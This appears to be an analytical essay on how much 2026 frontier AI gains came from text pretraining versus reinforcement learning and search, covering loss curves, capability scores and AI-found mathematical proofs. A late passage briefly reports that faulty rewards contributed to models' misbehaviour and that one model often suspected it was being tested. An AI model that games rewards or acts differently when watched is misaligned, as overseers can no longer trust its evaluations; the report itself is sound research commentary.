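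A stronger model can stand in for a missing answer key, as GPT-4o did for R-Zero and two models did for MASS, but the measurement may be rough. Even on maths questions with definite answers, the estimates for R-Zero's third round differed. 63% of the labels were correct when judged against GPT-4o's answers, and 49% in the check with Gemini, though some of that gap may be due to the different samples. For the strongest model, there is no better model to use as a judge, and other models that learned from similar text may share its mistakes.

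Developers can still mix in questions with known answers and stop when accuracy on those falls. This will catch a general decline if the model's errors on easy, checkable questions resemble its errors on the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues' results suggest they may not, since labels for an easy task transferred well to a harder one with a large model but poorly with a small one. When a later outcome can test an answer, such as a predicted measurement or a treatment plan, someone can also wait for the result, which is slower but provides feedback that doesn't come from the model.

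## How much of the 2026 frontier results came from pretraining on text

In September and October 2026, OpenAI's models settled two famous problems in mathematics. None of the self-teaching methods described so far had produced knowledge that was new to everyone. The models' training began with predicting a very large body of text, so these results are the best recent case for learning by reading. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence comes from training a predictor on a large corpus, and that the other methods mostly make use of it. But developers also train such models with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI ran thousands of copies at once on one of the two problems.

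### Why prediction is compression

Pachocki treats a predictor of text and a compressor of text as equivalent. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, derives the link from the number of bits needed to store a text $X$ of $T$ tokens:

$$L(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token takes one bit to encode if the model gives it a probability of one half, and ten bits if the probability is 1 in 1,024. Arithmetic coding can encode a whole text in close to the sum of these amounts, within a couple of bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. It then divides the slice of the text's actual first token among the possible second tokens, and so on. The final slice is as wide as the probability of the whole text. Any binary number inside that slice identifies the text, and a wide slice needs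 only a short number. Someone with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover every token.

Pretraining loss is this total divided by the number of tokens, except that the logarithm has a different base. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the compressed file. *tufazip* (He, 2026) used a small language model to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105.4 million bytes, including the decoder. That is 0.84 bits per byte, within the range Shannon estimated for English.

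A compressor can also serve as a predictor, since storing a continuation in fewer bits amounts to assigning it a higher probability. Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that preserve the ordering of their inputs. But the equivalence fails for other compressors if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do.

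The evidence that good compression amounts to intelligence is empirical, not mathematical. Pass cites earlier experiments in which language models that compressed text better also tended to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### OpenAI's record of prediction

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

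For comparison, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and at 47% it would score 0.76.

Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the record for the evaluation group METR, covering 13 models tested on the same text. The log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, a fall of 0.14 would have taken more than six years. The multiple is uncertain, since other ways of fitting the trend give values from four to ten.

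The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, which is a narrow basis for a claim about learning from books and papers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that there was little test text, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

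Anthropic's loss curve makes a pure artefact less likely. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article presenting the curve, gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic used different test text, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, but its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

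OpenAI's record doesn't show what data or methods caused the drop. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. At Anthropic, Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training, less than many outsiders had assumed.

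Even a drop that came entirely from pretraining would not show how much a model learned from human writing, because pretraining text can include synthetic data. Kaplan lists synthetic data among Anthropic's main uses of computing power, and the K2 Team generated trillions of tokens of it.

### Large gains with almost no change in loss

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, show each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

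| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

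GPT-4.5 is also evidence for pretraining, because OpenAI did not train it to reason at length and it still beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points. The actual rise was 27, including whatever later training contributed. The gain per unit of loss is therefore not constant, so the drop in loss can't be used to divide the 27 points between pretraining and later training.

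The timing of progress also suggests that training after pretraining contributed. The top score on the capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, links this to reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into 2026, separates the trend by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The suggested explanation is that each company sped up once, when it adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale.

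But reinforcement learning was not the only change, because models also began to write out long reasoning and developers used more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. If so, some of its benefit is specific to the conditions that models are trained in.

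If prediction drives ability, ability should have improved faster when loss fell steeply in 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break at that point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning, and the benchmarks let them use a lot of it. Getting better at this can raise scores when the loss is flat, and slower progress at it could hide the benefit of a better base model. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that was reviewed less than METR's reports.

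Pachocki reports that letting a model reason before it predicts text does not lower its perplexity. Perplexity therefore seems to measure something that reasoning can't replace, but it doesn't measure what reasoning contributes to solving a problem. Methods that reward reasoning about raw text try to capture that contribution, but so far they have been tried only with much smaller models.

### An estimate from models with public weights

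For closed models, outsiders have only a few pairs of numbers. Models with public weights allow a more systematic comparison, because anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a November 2026 post, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted the equation

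$$\text{ECI} = a + b \cdot (\text{log-perplexity of the base model}) + c \cdot (\text{release date})$$

where ECI is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient $c$ measures how much the score rises each year among models that predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points. The best scores of open-weight models were rising by 13.3 points a year, so the improvement at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

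The test text was newer than any of the models' training data. Ivanov measured perplexity separately on code, web pages and a mixed collection, and the choice made little difference. This makes OpenAI's use of code less of a concern, though Ivanov tested other companies' models.

The release date stands for everything apart from the loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, better demonstrations and longer reasoning. The remaining 48% is not a reliable measure of the share that came from pretraining on text, because some of these improvements may work only on a good base model. In that case, the contributions of pretraining and the later improvements multiply and have no separate shares. The estimate also comes from a small sample of nineteen models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

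### Why reinforcement learning helps after prediction

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two stages can depend on each other. The task is to multiply a list of numbers, each either +1 or −1. Most examples in the training text give only the list and the answer, but a share $p$ also include the running product after each number.

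Each step of the running product is easy to learn. Getting the answer in a single step is extremely hard for a neural network when the list is long. After pretraining, the model writes the steps as often as the text did, and is then right. The rest of the time it guesses, and is right half the time. Its accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

If $p$ is 25%, the accuracy is 62.5%. But a model that always picks its most likely next token gives the short answer every time, so it does no better than guessing. In the experiments, pretraining alone taught the model to write out the steps reliably only when $p$ was above about one third.

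Now suppose the model trains on its own correct answers. In 25 of 100 attempts, it writes out the steps and is always right. In the other 75, it guesses and is right about 37.5 times. Answers with steps make up 25 of the 62.5 correct ones, or 40%, which is already above the threshold. Training on these answers teaches the model to reason, even though the reward depends only on whether an answer is right.

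In the experiments with lists of 50 numbers and $p$ at 25%, accuracy was still at chance after more than ten million training examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% with a tiny fraction of that many examples. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it began too early in pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in multiplication and in a Llama 3 model trained on school and competition mathematics.

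This theory fits Pachocki's word "harnessing" well, because the good method was in the text and the later stage made the model use it. However, the researchers assume that the text contains correct demonstrations, even if they are rare. No text contained a solution to an open problem. A model might have read every technique that a new proof uses, but it would still have to find the right combination, which the theory doesn't cover.

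Anthropic has published limited evidence that a better base model gains more from later training. It put four models of increasing strength through that training at the same time and scored their misbehaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, then 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. The tests measured conduct, so they provide only indirect evidence about mathematical ability.

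### The mathematics of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer has checked it.

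The second result concerns the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved it on October 18. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

Both results exceed human performance in the third sense, because nobody had proved them before. No answer key existed, and the proofs could not have come from imitating any one mathematician. These results are much stronger evidence than the exam scores and rankings in the earlier experiments.

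It is harder to say how much of this came from pretraining. Pachocki ties the mathematics to a loss of 0.76, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. From this, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Pachocki's argument implies that there would be a threshold in loss. But a newer model usually differs from the last one in its later training too, so the matching figures can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

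The search also contributed to the results. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, the Navier–Stokes effort took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Neither the loss nor the capability index measures what a model can do with that much search. AlphaGo Zero also owed much of its strength to search.

Mathematics is also the subject where reinforcement learning has the most reliable rewards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If predicting text were enough, progress might be more even, since people have written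 a great deal of philosophy. The contrast is only suggestive, because progress in mathematics is also easier to recognise.

OpenAI's models found the proof on local smoothing and, the next day, wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This order suggests that Lean confirmed a finished proof and did not guide the search step by step. It does not show whether a proof checker also supplied rewards during the models' training, as one did for AlphaProof.

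### What is known about the human input

Kaplan says Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to teach models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. The company runs thousands of training environments, each with tasks and a reward, and mistakes in some rewards contributed to recent misbehaviour by the models. Anthropic also still pays people to help select preferred outputs, so human annotation remained part of frontier training in 2026, although the amount is not public.

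These details come from Anthropic, while the two mathematical results came from OpenAI. The companies probably use similar methods, but that is an inference.

| Human contribution | What is known | What is undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Both companies pretrain on very large collections, and Anthropic also uses synthetic data | The share that people wrote, and which data lowered the loss in 2026 |
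| Questions | People posed both mathematical problems, and Anthropic trains in thousands of environments | Who or what wrote the training tasks, and how many involved advanced mathematics |
| Answers | Neither problem had a known solution | How many expert proofs or worked solutions OpenAI used as demonstrations |
| Judgement of quality | A computer checked both final proofs, and paid workers judge some of Anthropic's outputs | Whether a proof checker, an answer key or another model scored OpenAI's training attempts |

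A dispute over credit shows why the missing details matter. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work. OpenAI also says that prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If the idea did come from that work or those prompts, a human expert supplied part of the solution, and the result would be weaker evidence of what a model can find by itself. The proof would still be correct, because the computer's check does not depend on where the idea came from.
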